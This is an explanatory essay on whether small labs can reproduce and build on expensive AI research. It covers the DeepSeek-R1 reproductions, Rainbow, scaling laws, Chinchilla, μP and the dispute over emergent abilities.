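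The American frontier labs disclose less than DeepSeek did. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training compute, citing competition and safety. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still keep the parameters, training data and training code of their best models private. Most of what they publish with a new model describes the finished product, such as benchmark scores and safety tests. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary is not enough to rebuild the dataset.

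Outsiders can't rerun the training of these models at any price. They can re-test a model through the company's paid service, as long as the company keeps that version available. If the company has described a method, they can try it at small scale. They can also look for a way to test a claim without the company's help.

### Rebuilding a model in the open

Some groups have responded by building comparable models and releasing them openly. BLOOM, the BigScience collaboration's 176-billion-parameter model, was almost exactly the size of GPT-3, whose parameters and data OpenAI had kept private. Training took about three and a half months on 384 A100s, or 1.08 million GPU-hours, which would take about 31 years on four A100s.

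BigScience trained BLOOM on data it assembled itself, in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, rather than on GPT-3's data, so a difference in scores between the two models couldn't confirm or refute anything OpenAI had reported. The project did show that a public collaboration could train a model of that size, and it gave outsiders a model whose internals they could study.

Public data and code don't make a full rerun feasible for a small lab, as the thirty-year estimate for Olmo 3 on four H100s showed, but they do make partial reruns possible. Khandelwal and colleagues name Pythia and OLMo as rare examples of models with fully public data and code. EleutherAI also published the order of the Pythia models' training data and a copy of each model from every 1,000 steps. A student can load one of these copies, change something, and repeat only the next 1,000 of the 143,000 steps.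 By the benchmark's timings, that takes four A100s about three hours for Pythia-1B and a little over a day for Pythia-6.9B. A small lab can run this kind of controlled pre-training experiment many times, although the result applies only to that stretch of training.

### The cheap reproductions of DeepSeek-R1

R1 was the most copied expensive result of 2025. Much of the interest was in its forerunner, R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model that had learned only to continue text, using problems whose answers a program could check and reward when correct. DeepSeek gave the model no examples of good reasoning. As training went on, the model wrote longer solutions and more often stopped to correct itself, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

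*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or the published $294,000 at $2 an hour. Training R1-Zero alone would take almost three years on four of these GPUs. The total also excludes DeepSeek's earlier preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

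Within days, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley had a version that cost under $30. Their *TinyZero* applied the method to a three-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. The task was the number game from the television show Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reports that the model learned to correct itself. The Independent's headline, *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, is misleading, because the group had reproduced one effect in one game and their model couldn't do most of what R1 can.

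The effect has held up fairly well. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that the same kind of training, applied to a range of base models, raised the share of problems a model solved at least once in several attempts by 10 to 30 percentage points. The training failed when the problems were too hard for the base model, which makes sense because a model that never produces a correct answer never earns a reward.

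DeepSeek's explanation has held up less well. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek's base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. It already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its own work. Reinforcement learning made this more frequent, but the self-correcting answers weren't necessarily more accurate. The test was possible only because DeepSeek had released the base model, which is too large for a desktop computer. Its 685 billion parameters fill more memory than eight A100s have, even at one byte each.

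Liu and colleagues also questioned the growing length of the answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and then makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. The push on each token is proportional to

(*R* − *m*) ÷ (*s* × *L*)

where *R* is the answer's reward, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, and *L* is the answer's length in tokens. A wrong answer has a reward below the mean, so the push is negative and makes its tokens less likely. Because of the division by *L*, each token of a 2,000-token wrong answer gets only half the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token one. The model can therefore drift towards long wrong answers without reasoning any better. Liu and colleagues removed the division by *s* and by *L*, and the drift stopped.

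With the corrected algorithm, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, after 27 hours of training on eight A100s. That was a record for a reproduction of this kind, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the model solved 13. R1 scores about 80%.

The Qwen models may also have learned to answer questions before reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen's mathematics models did about 60% better when given only a question than when first shown four worked examples, which is odd for a model trained only to continue text. They suspect that Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs in the pre-training data. If so, reproductions that start from Qwen overstate what reinforcement learning can do from scratch. Alibaba hasn't published the data, so outsiders can't check.

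The cheapest reproductions depend on R1 itself. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, nearly doubled a small model's AIME 2024 score, from 7 problems to 13, for $9 including evaluation. All the experiments in the paper cost $526 on two GPUs. They saved money by training only a small set of added parameters. But they started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's answers, so the $9 covered only the improvement to an expensive result.

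Researchers have had the most success reproducing this kind of imitation, called distillation. DeepSeek never released the 800,000 examples it used to train its smaller models, so other teams made their own by having R1 solve fresh problems. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two 32-billion-parameter models trained on such examples scored 72.7% and 73.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for DeepSeek's own version. However, only two of the projects they surveyed reported removing known test questions from their training data. None of these teams could have done this if DeepSeek had kept R1's parameters private.

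### Repeating Rainbow on small games

The R1 reproductions changed the model, the task and the training data at once, which makes it hard to tell why a result differed. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) made a cleaner comparison by testing whether an expensive study's conclusions would have been the same on tasks that need little compute.

Rainbow, which DeepMind published in 2018, combined six improvements to DQN, an earlier program that had learned to play Atari video games. Training it on one game took about five days on a P100, a data-centre GPU of the time. Evaluating one version of the program with five runs on each of 57 games therefore takes about 34,200 GPU-hours, not counting tuning. Obando-Ceron and Castro point out that a single P100 cost about $6,000, or about twenty months of the average South American minimum wage.

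"Revisiting Rainbow" tested the six improvements by adding each one to DQN and by removing each one from the full Rainbow, as DeepMind had done. Its tasks were much smaller than DeepMind's. Four were classic control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and an ordinary processor could train an agent on the slowest in under two hours. The other five were miniature Atari games, which took 12 to 14 hours each on a P100 GPU.

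The main conclusion held, since the full combination was again the best overall choice. The results differed for distributional learning, in which the program predicts the whole range of possible future scores instead of the average. It had clearly helped on the full Atari games, but on some of the small tasks it made DQN worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the results.

Small tasks also allowed more careful statistics. Ten runs of each control problem gave inconclusive results, so Obando-Ceron and Castro did 100, which would have been impractical on full Atari games. They also found that a simpler way of measuring prediction errors beat the one DQN used. The improvement held on 60 full Atari games if they also replaced DQN's old method of updating the parameters. But that check covered four combinations of settings with five runs per game, or 1,200 runs, which would take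 thousands of GPU-days at roughly Rainbow's speed. A small lab could have made the initial finding, but Castro worked at Google, which could pay to confirm it.

As Obando-Ceron and Castro acknowledge, revisiting a finding is much easier than making it. They already knew which six improvements to combine, so their cheap experiments can't show that a small lab would have picked the same six.

The full Atari experiment now takes much less computing. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, came close to the original median score with a modified version that needed a twentieth of the data and 7.5 hours on one GPU for each run. At that speed, five runs on each of the 57 games would take four GPUs about three weeks. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, kept the usual 200 million frames per game and trained a much stronger program in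 12 hours per run on a high-end desktop PC. The same set of runs would then take a tenth of the original 34,200 hours.

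## Do findings made at one scale hold at another?

Distributional learning helped on full Atari games but hurt performance on some of the small tasks in the Rainbow experiments. If findings often change like this with the size of the experiment, a student with four GPUs and a company doing huge runs can't rely on each other's results. The best evidence on this question comes from pre-training, where researchers can run the same recipe with compute budgets that differ by factors of thousands and compare the results.

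### Scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure a language model's error by its loss. They give the model text it hasn't seen, look up the probability it assigned to each token that came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%.

A scaling law predicts the loss from the training compute *C*:

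loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit *A* and the exponent α to a set of training runs. Extra compute helps more when α is larger, but all the measured values are small. With α = 0.1, halving the part of the loss above *E* takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much compute. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why language models follow this kind of curve. A scaling law therefore summarises past runs, and anyone who uses it to plan a much larger run is assuming that the curve keeps its shape.

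Now suppose that an old training method follows a law with the constants *A* and α, and a new method follows one with *B* and β. The compute-equivalent gain *f*(*C*) is the factor by which the new method cuts the compute: with *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) it reaches the loss that the old method reaches with *C*. *E* is the same for both methods, so it cancels out, and setting the two losses equal gives

*B* × (*C* ÷ *f*(*C*))^(−β) = *A* × *C*^(−α)

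which rearranges to

*f*(*C*) = (*A* ÷ *B*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

Suppose loss falls as a power of compute, and a new method raises the exponent from 0.10 to 0.12 without changing the constant in front. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss is then *C*^(1 − 0.10/0.12), or *C*^(1/6), where *C* is the compute the old method needs. This factor grows tenfold for each millionfold rise in *C*, so a method that halves the compute for a student's model would cut it by 95% in a run a million times larger.

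If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every budget, so a student can measure it on a tiny model and a company can expect the same saving. If the exponents differ, the two curves cross at some budget. Below that budget the old method is better, so a lab that copies a new method from a company's paper could get worse results than if it had kept the old one.

### How much progress depends on scale?

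The biggest change in language models in the past decade was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Nearly all current language models use some version of the Transformer.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed hundreds of published models and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the Transformer contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold figure by combining the gains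 from individual improvements.

The team, mostly at MIT, began with ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time to see how much it contributes. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach. Most changes saved little compute. A newer activation function (the simple operation that each unit applies to its input) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding the order of the tokens reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps values inside the network in a sensible range, reduced it by a factor of 1.87.

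The changes gave a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. Four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 should have given a combined gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the whole path from the LSTM to a modern Transformer, the expected gain from the ablations was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raises the total to about 76×, which is still almost 300 times too small.

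Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. The fitted exponents relating reducible loss to compute were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so halving the reducible loss would take about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a Transformer.

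A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, so the team treated the later improvements as scale-independent. This is a fair approximation, but a gap of only 0.004 in the exponent would make the gain grow by a factor of 1.8 as compute rises a millionfold.

They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that budget the reconstructed gain over the LSTM is 3,360×, made up of three factors:

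- 352× from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer
- 3.7× from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6× from everything else

Gains multiply, so the team divided the credit on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88%. Both depend on scale.

The 88% is much less certain than the 7.9× and the 29×. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger than anything the team ran. At a loss of 4.4, a model typically gives the right token a probability of 1.2%. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. They also warn that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, because few people have tuned LSTMs at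 many sizes. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total in every variation they tried.

The research organisation Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that the share is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One found a 20× gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and the other 7× at 10²² FLOP, so the size of the effect is unsettled.

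Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with large budgets gain more from new methods than small builders do. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new methods may have given a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× they attribute to better hardware. But an academic lab can use far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP. Four A100s running for a week, at the utilisation of the original Pythia-1B run, deliver about 2.8 × 10²⁰. By the fitted exponents, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at that budget is only about three times smaller than at the 2023 budget. A small lab in 2026 therefore gets much of the benefit of the Transformer, but it could easily miss the next change of this kind if it tested the idea on models with a few million parameters.

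Better data may be a case where small labs gain more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on every combination of seven published model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Their largest budget was 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a day on one A100. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Newer data raised scores by 12.0 and newer recipes by 3.7.

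Patel and Han don't expect this ratio to hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text does more damage, while changes to training recipes mostly made larger runs possible. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering data helps at small budgets but hurts at very large ones. If that is right, a company training at a very large budget could correctly report that filtering is a waste of effort, and a small lab that stopped filtering as a result would end up with a worse model.

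### How small experiments misled the field

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), a team mostly at OpenAI, made scaling laws famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. They also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, *C*, between a larger model and more training text, and found that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73. By this rule, a lab with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

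Companies followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and trained on slightly fewer tokens.

DeepMind then checked the rule with larger runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways. One was to fix a budget, train models of many sizes that each used exactly that budget, and find the size with the lowest loss. They did this for nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and drew a line through the best sizes. Another was to fit a formula with separate terms for model size *N* and training tokens *D*:

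loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

All three methods gave an exponent between 0.46 and 0.50 instead of 0.73, so model size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

For Gopher's budget, this meant a model a quarter of the size trained on over four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. The run would take four A100s about forty years. No university could have done it, but everyone who trains language models could use the result. A smaller model is also cheaper for others to run and fine-tune.

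Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the extra compute needed to follow the 2020 rule. It implies that the two rules are equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but that the newer rule needs 3.7 times less compute at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 11 times less at GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A lab that compared the rules on a single GPU for a day would have found no difference.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had set the learning rate badly. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and labs usually lower it towards the end of a run, which they call decay. Kaplan's team had set the decay for very long runs, then used losses from partway through those runs as the results for shorter ones.

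Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the error. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and corrected one thing at a time. They started from the raw 2020 exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's team had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for its large batches.

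| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None (copy of the 2020 set-up) | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

Three of these mistakes come from using one set-up for models of very different sizes:

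- **Output layer.** The last layer of a language model turns its internal values into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens however small the model is. Kaplan's team left this layer out of the count, which missed about 10% of the compute for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest.
- **Warm-up.** Every run had a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The best training length for many small models was shorter than this, so the experiment made small models look as if they needed more data than they did. When larger models then needed only a little more, researchers concluded that data mattered less as budgets grew.
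- **Batch size.** Each step used about half a million tokens, so a small model with a small budget had only a few hundred steps in which to learn.

Porian and colleagues acknowledge that each of these problems fades as models grow. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, but made little difference at the largest. Copying a large lab's settings can therefore make a small model perform worse, even when those settings work well for a large one.

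Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the counting mistake independently. They used Chinchilla's formula to simulate runs at the sizes Kaplan's team had used, leaving out the parameters that depend on the vocabulary. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving some out gave 0.74. So the mistake was detectable in models that fit on any desktop GPU, but nobody had looked for it there until the expensive experiment showed a problem.

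The corrected small experiments predict large runs surprisingly well. Porian and colleagues extrapolated from budgets of up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to Chinchilla's, which is about 23,000 times larger, and their estimate of the best model size was within 15% of Chinchilla's size. Tuning the settings and running one experiment would take four A100s about nine days at the utilisation assumed above. But the team knew the answer in advance, and without a known exponent to match, it would be much harder to know when to stop correcting an experiment.

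Researchers are still checking Chinchilla's rule. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula with separate terms for size and data, which changed the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts in the original data in several ways and found that the main results survived sizeable errors, though systematic errors affected them most.

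Extrapolating the loss itself is less reliable. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a newer one on several sets of runs. In one test, the error of Chinchilla's formula rose from 2.5 inside the range used for fitting to 9.8 far outside it, while the newer formula's error rose from 0.8 to 1.6. The choice of small runs also matters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests formulas fitted to runs that all have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Chinchilla's formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's explained only 50%. A small lab can avoid this problem with little extra compute by varying the ratio.

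### How to make small experiments predictive

Tuning is the most expensive part of many projects, so labs would like to tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. This often fails when networks are set up in the usual way, because the best learning rate changes with the network's width (the number of units in each layer).

A toy network shows why the same learning rate can have a larger effect in a wider network. Suppose its output is the input multiplied by the sum of *u* × *v* over *n* units, where each unit has its own parameters *u* and *v*. Normally the starting values of *u* have a typical size of 1 and those of *v* have a typical size of 1/√*n*, which keeps the first output moderate at any width. But one training step adds a small multiple of each *u* to its *v*, so the output now includes a small multiple of the sum of *u*² over all the units, which is about *n*. With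 the same learning rate, this added term is therefore about 32 times as large in a network with 8,192 units as in one with 256.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) removed the dependence on width. Their method, μP (maximal update parametrisation), gives the *v* parameters smaller starting values and divides their learning rate by *n*. This keeps the troublesome term about the same size at any width, and similar rules cover the other layers of a real network. In a small image classifier, the best learning rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

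The same team used μP to tune a language model with 40 million parameters and copied the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat OpenAI's published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pre-training.

Yang and colleagues also note that settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), don't carry over and have to be tuned again. Settings may also not carry over to different data or tasks. They have a mathematical argument for carrying settings across widths, but only experiments to support doing so across depths, batch sizes and training lengths.

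Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, tested a simple version of μP at Google DeepMind. It kept the best learning rate stable as models grew, but it did not lower the final loss or make the models more tolerant of a badly chosen rate.

A lab can also measure the best learning rate at several small model sizes and fit a curve to predict it for larger ones. Porian and colleagues tuned their larger models this way. They concluded afterwards that using models of up to 57 million parameters would have been enough, and would have taken about 35 hours on one A100.

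More recent work uses the same approach. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven widths and gave each trial only 5% of a normal training budget. Patel and Han tested five combinations of model size and training length and fitted a formula for most of their recipes. They checked it on models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the predicted learning rates were at or near the best. This is a useful check but a short extrapolation, and it doesn't show how well the fitted rates would work in a model a thousand times larger.

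Small models can also help to explain why large runs fail. Teams training very large Transformers have reported that runs failed with settings that worked for smaller models. One cause is in attention, the part of a Transformer that scores how relevant each token is. In a 22-billion-parameter vision model, the scores grew so large that the model put all its weight on a single token and training collapsed. The fix, QK-layernorm, rescales the two sets of values used to calculate the scores.

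Wortsman and colleagues caused the same failure in small models by raising the learning rate. QK-layernorm worked there too, and with it they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, far above normal. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, they reproduced a second failure, in which the model's output scores drift towards very negative numbers.

They also measured how the largest attention score grew with model size and learning rate, and extrapolated the trend to predict that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the larger model at that rate, it became unstable.

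These results cover failures that build up slowly. Wortsman and colleagues didn't study sudden spikes in the loss, but these aren't confined to huge models either. Patel and Han saw spikes in the corrections to the parameters when training their GPT-3 recipe on one of the text collections, at budgets of no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also suspect that their experiments undervalue QK-layernorm, because small models trained at normal learning rates rarely need it. To find out whether such a fix is useful, a small lab should deliberately train under conditions where the problem appears, as Wortsman and colleagues did.

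### Which findings carry over?

A finding that one method outperforms another is likely to hold at other scales if the gain is the same at several budgets, with both methods tuned separately at each budget and all the compute counted. Results from a single budget can't show whether the gain is constant or grows with scale.

The budgets should also be far apart. With an exponent of about 0.1, an error of 1% in the reducible loss becomes an error of about 10% in the gain. If the true exponents are 0.10 and 0.12, the gain grows by only 26% between budgets that differ by a factor of four, and noise could easily hide that. Over a factor of a hundred, it more than doubles. A lab with enough compute for one run of 10¹⁹ FLOP can learn more by also comparing the methods at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, which adds only 11% to the compute used.

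If the gain from a change stays flat as scale grows, researchers can use the same figure at other scales, with some caution about very long extrapolations. Many small changes to the Transformer seem to be of this kind, including activation functions and the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns corrections into parameter updates). If the gain rises or falls steadily, researchers can trust its direction but not its size at a distant scale. This applies to new architectures, data filtering and the division of compute between model size and data. A setting given as a fixed number, such as 3,000 warm-up steps, shouldn't be copied to another scale without testing, though a rule that expresses it in terms of model size may carry over.

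Most of this evidence concerns pre-training loss. Forethought says that nobody has a comparable curve for reinforcement learning, but suspects that the benefits of reinforcement learning also grow with scale because small models earn too few rewards. Small models may also lack some abilities entirely, in which case comparing small runs cannot detect a method that improves those abilities.

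## What do small labs gain from results they could not have produced?

If a skill appears only in very large models, researchers with four GPUs can't study it by training small ones. They can still use what a richer lab publishes, which may range from only a score to the trained model with its data and code.

### Cheaper versions

Even a bare score shows that a method can work, and it gives other researchers something to aim at with less compute.

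Neural architecture search is an example. People usually design a network by hand, choosing its layers and the connections between them. Zoph, Le and colleagues at Google used another network, the controller, to propose designs instead. Their program trained each design, measured its accuracy, and adjusted the controller to favour designs similar to the accurate ones. One search used 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours. Its best network misclassified 2.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

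Pham, Guan and colleagues (*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, 2018) pointed out that most of this compute went into training networks only to measure them once and throw their parameters away. Their program treats every candidate as a path through one large network, so all the candidates share parameters. It alternates between training those parameters and training the controller, and only the best design gets a full training run. The search took less than 16 hours on one GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card. The resulting network got 2.89% of the images wrong, or 24 more mistakes per 10,000 images than the network from the larger search. On a small standard text collection, the smaller search found a better language model than the original search, with a loss of 4.02 compared with 4.13.

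Four of the five people who developed this shortcut, including Zoph and Le, worked at Google, but afterwards anyone with a gaming graphics card could do research on architecture search.

In Go, a large saving in training compute came from outside the original lab. DeepMind had shown in 2017 that a program could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. Training its successor, AlphaZero, took several days on 5,000 TPUs, or about 41 TPU-years. Facebook's reproduction, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years on V100s, the data-centre GPU of the time. Wu (2019), working at the trading firm Jane Street, then described KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF's total.

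Much of KataGo's saving came from getting more information out of each game. Before each move, a program of this kind searches possible continuations. Its network learns which moves the search favored and who won the game, so a long game gives it hundreds of examples of good moves but only one result. Longer searches produce better examples of moves but fewer finished games. Wu used a long search on a quarter of the moves and a short one on the rest, and trained the network only on positions with a long search. KataGo also learned to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end, which gave the network information about where a game had gone wrong. Some of Wu's ideas came from Go programs older than AlphaZero, so not all of the saving depended on AlphaZero.

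KataGo's main run would take about four months on four V100s, but Wu released the code, trained models and data, and reported that several people had used the code to reach strong amateur level on a single GPU within days. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a project with limited compute, drew on several of KataGo's methods, though it warns that a split of compute that works for Go may not work for chess.

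### Re-scoring the emergent abilities

When a lab publishes its model's answers or sells access to it, outsiders can check the lab's claims about the model. The best-known such check concerns skills that small models seem to lack.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters answered 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit addition problems correctly.

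If these jumps are real, both small and large labs can draw the wrong conclusion from a failed experiment. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model couldn't reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and they suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters and about eight times the training compute, could do it.

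Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the score counts only answers in which all *L* tokens are right. If the tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, the score is *p*^*L*. For five-token answers:

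| Chance of getting each token right | Answers entirely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

The middle column jumps, although the model improves steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues could test whether skills appear suddenly as models grow because OpenAI sold access to four sizes of GPT-3. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers in two ways. Under exact matching, the skill appeared suddenly with size when the answers were four or five digits long. When they counted wrong tokens instead, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions, since a model that gets one in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred. On the larger test, the small models' accuracy was low but above chance.

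Google's models weren't open to queries, so the team used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Google had published the answers of one model family, LaMDA. The team re-scored these with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all the options are from the truth, and the jumps disappeared. They also trained small image networks and deliberately produced "emergent" abilities by choosing a harsh enough score. All of this took far less compute than training any of the language models.

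Wei and colleagues had already written that strict scoring might explain part of emergence, and the Stanford team didn't claim that emergence never happens. The dispute since then has been about how much strict scoring explains. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 may have only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also note that some plots in the Stanford paper use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. Their complaint about the Stanford paper's cut-off for a jump on BIG-Bench is weaker. They would lower the cut-off from 100 to somewhere between 20 and 100, but their own example of an obvious jump scores 8.5, which is still too low to count.

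*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) offers better evidence, which took a large budget to produce. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3's training. On four of twelve tests, including school mathematics problems and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then started to improve.

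On the exam questions, the same pattern appeared when the team measured the probability of the correct answer, which has no cut-off. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but a model can improve it just by becoming less sure of wrong answers. On a question with four options, complete confidence in a wrong answer scores 2, and spreading confidence evenly scores 0.75. Models with the same loss did equally well regardless of size, which suggests that the jump depends on how well a model has learned to predict text, and that increasing size is only one way to improve that.

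### Released models as instruments

Outsiders who can download a model can score its answers, change it and train it further. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used this access in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* to test a third explanation of the jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump between two sizes might be partly luck.

The Harvard team first trained hundreds of tiny Transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random starting values, and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that couldn't. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A curve drawn through one model of each size could therefore look smooth or show a sudden jump, depending on which group each model fell into.

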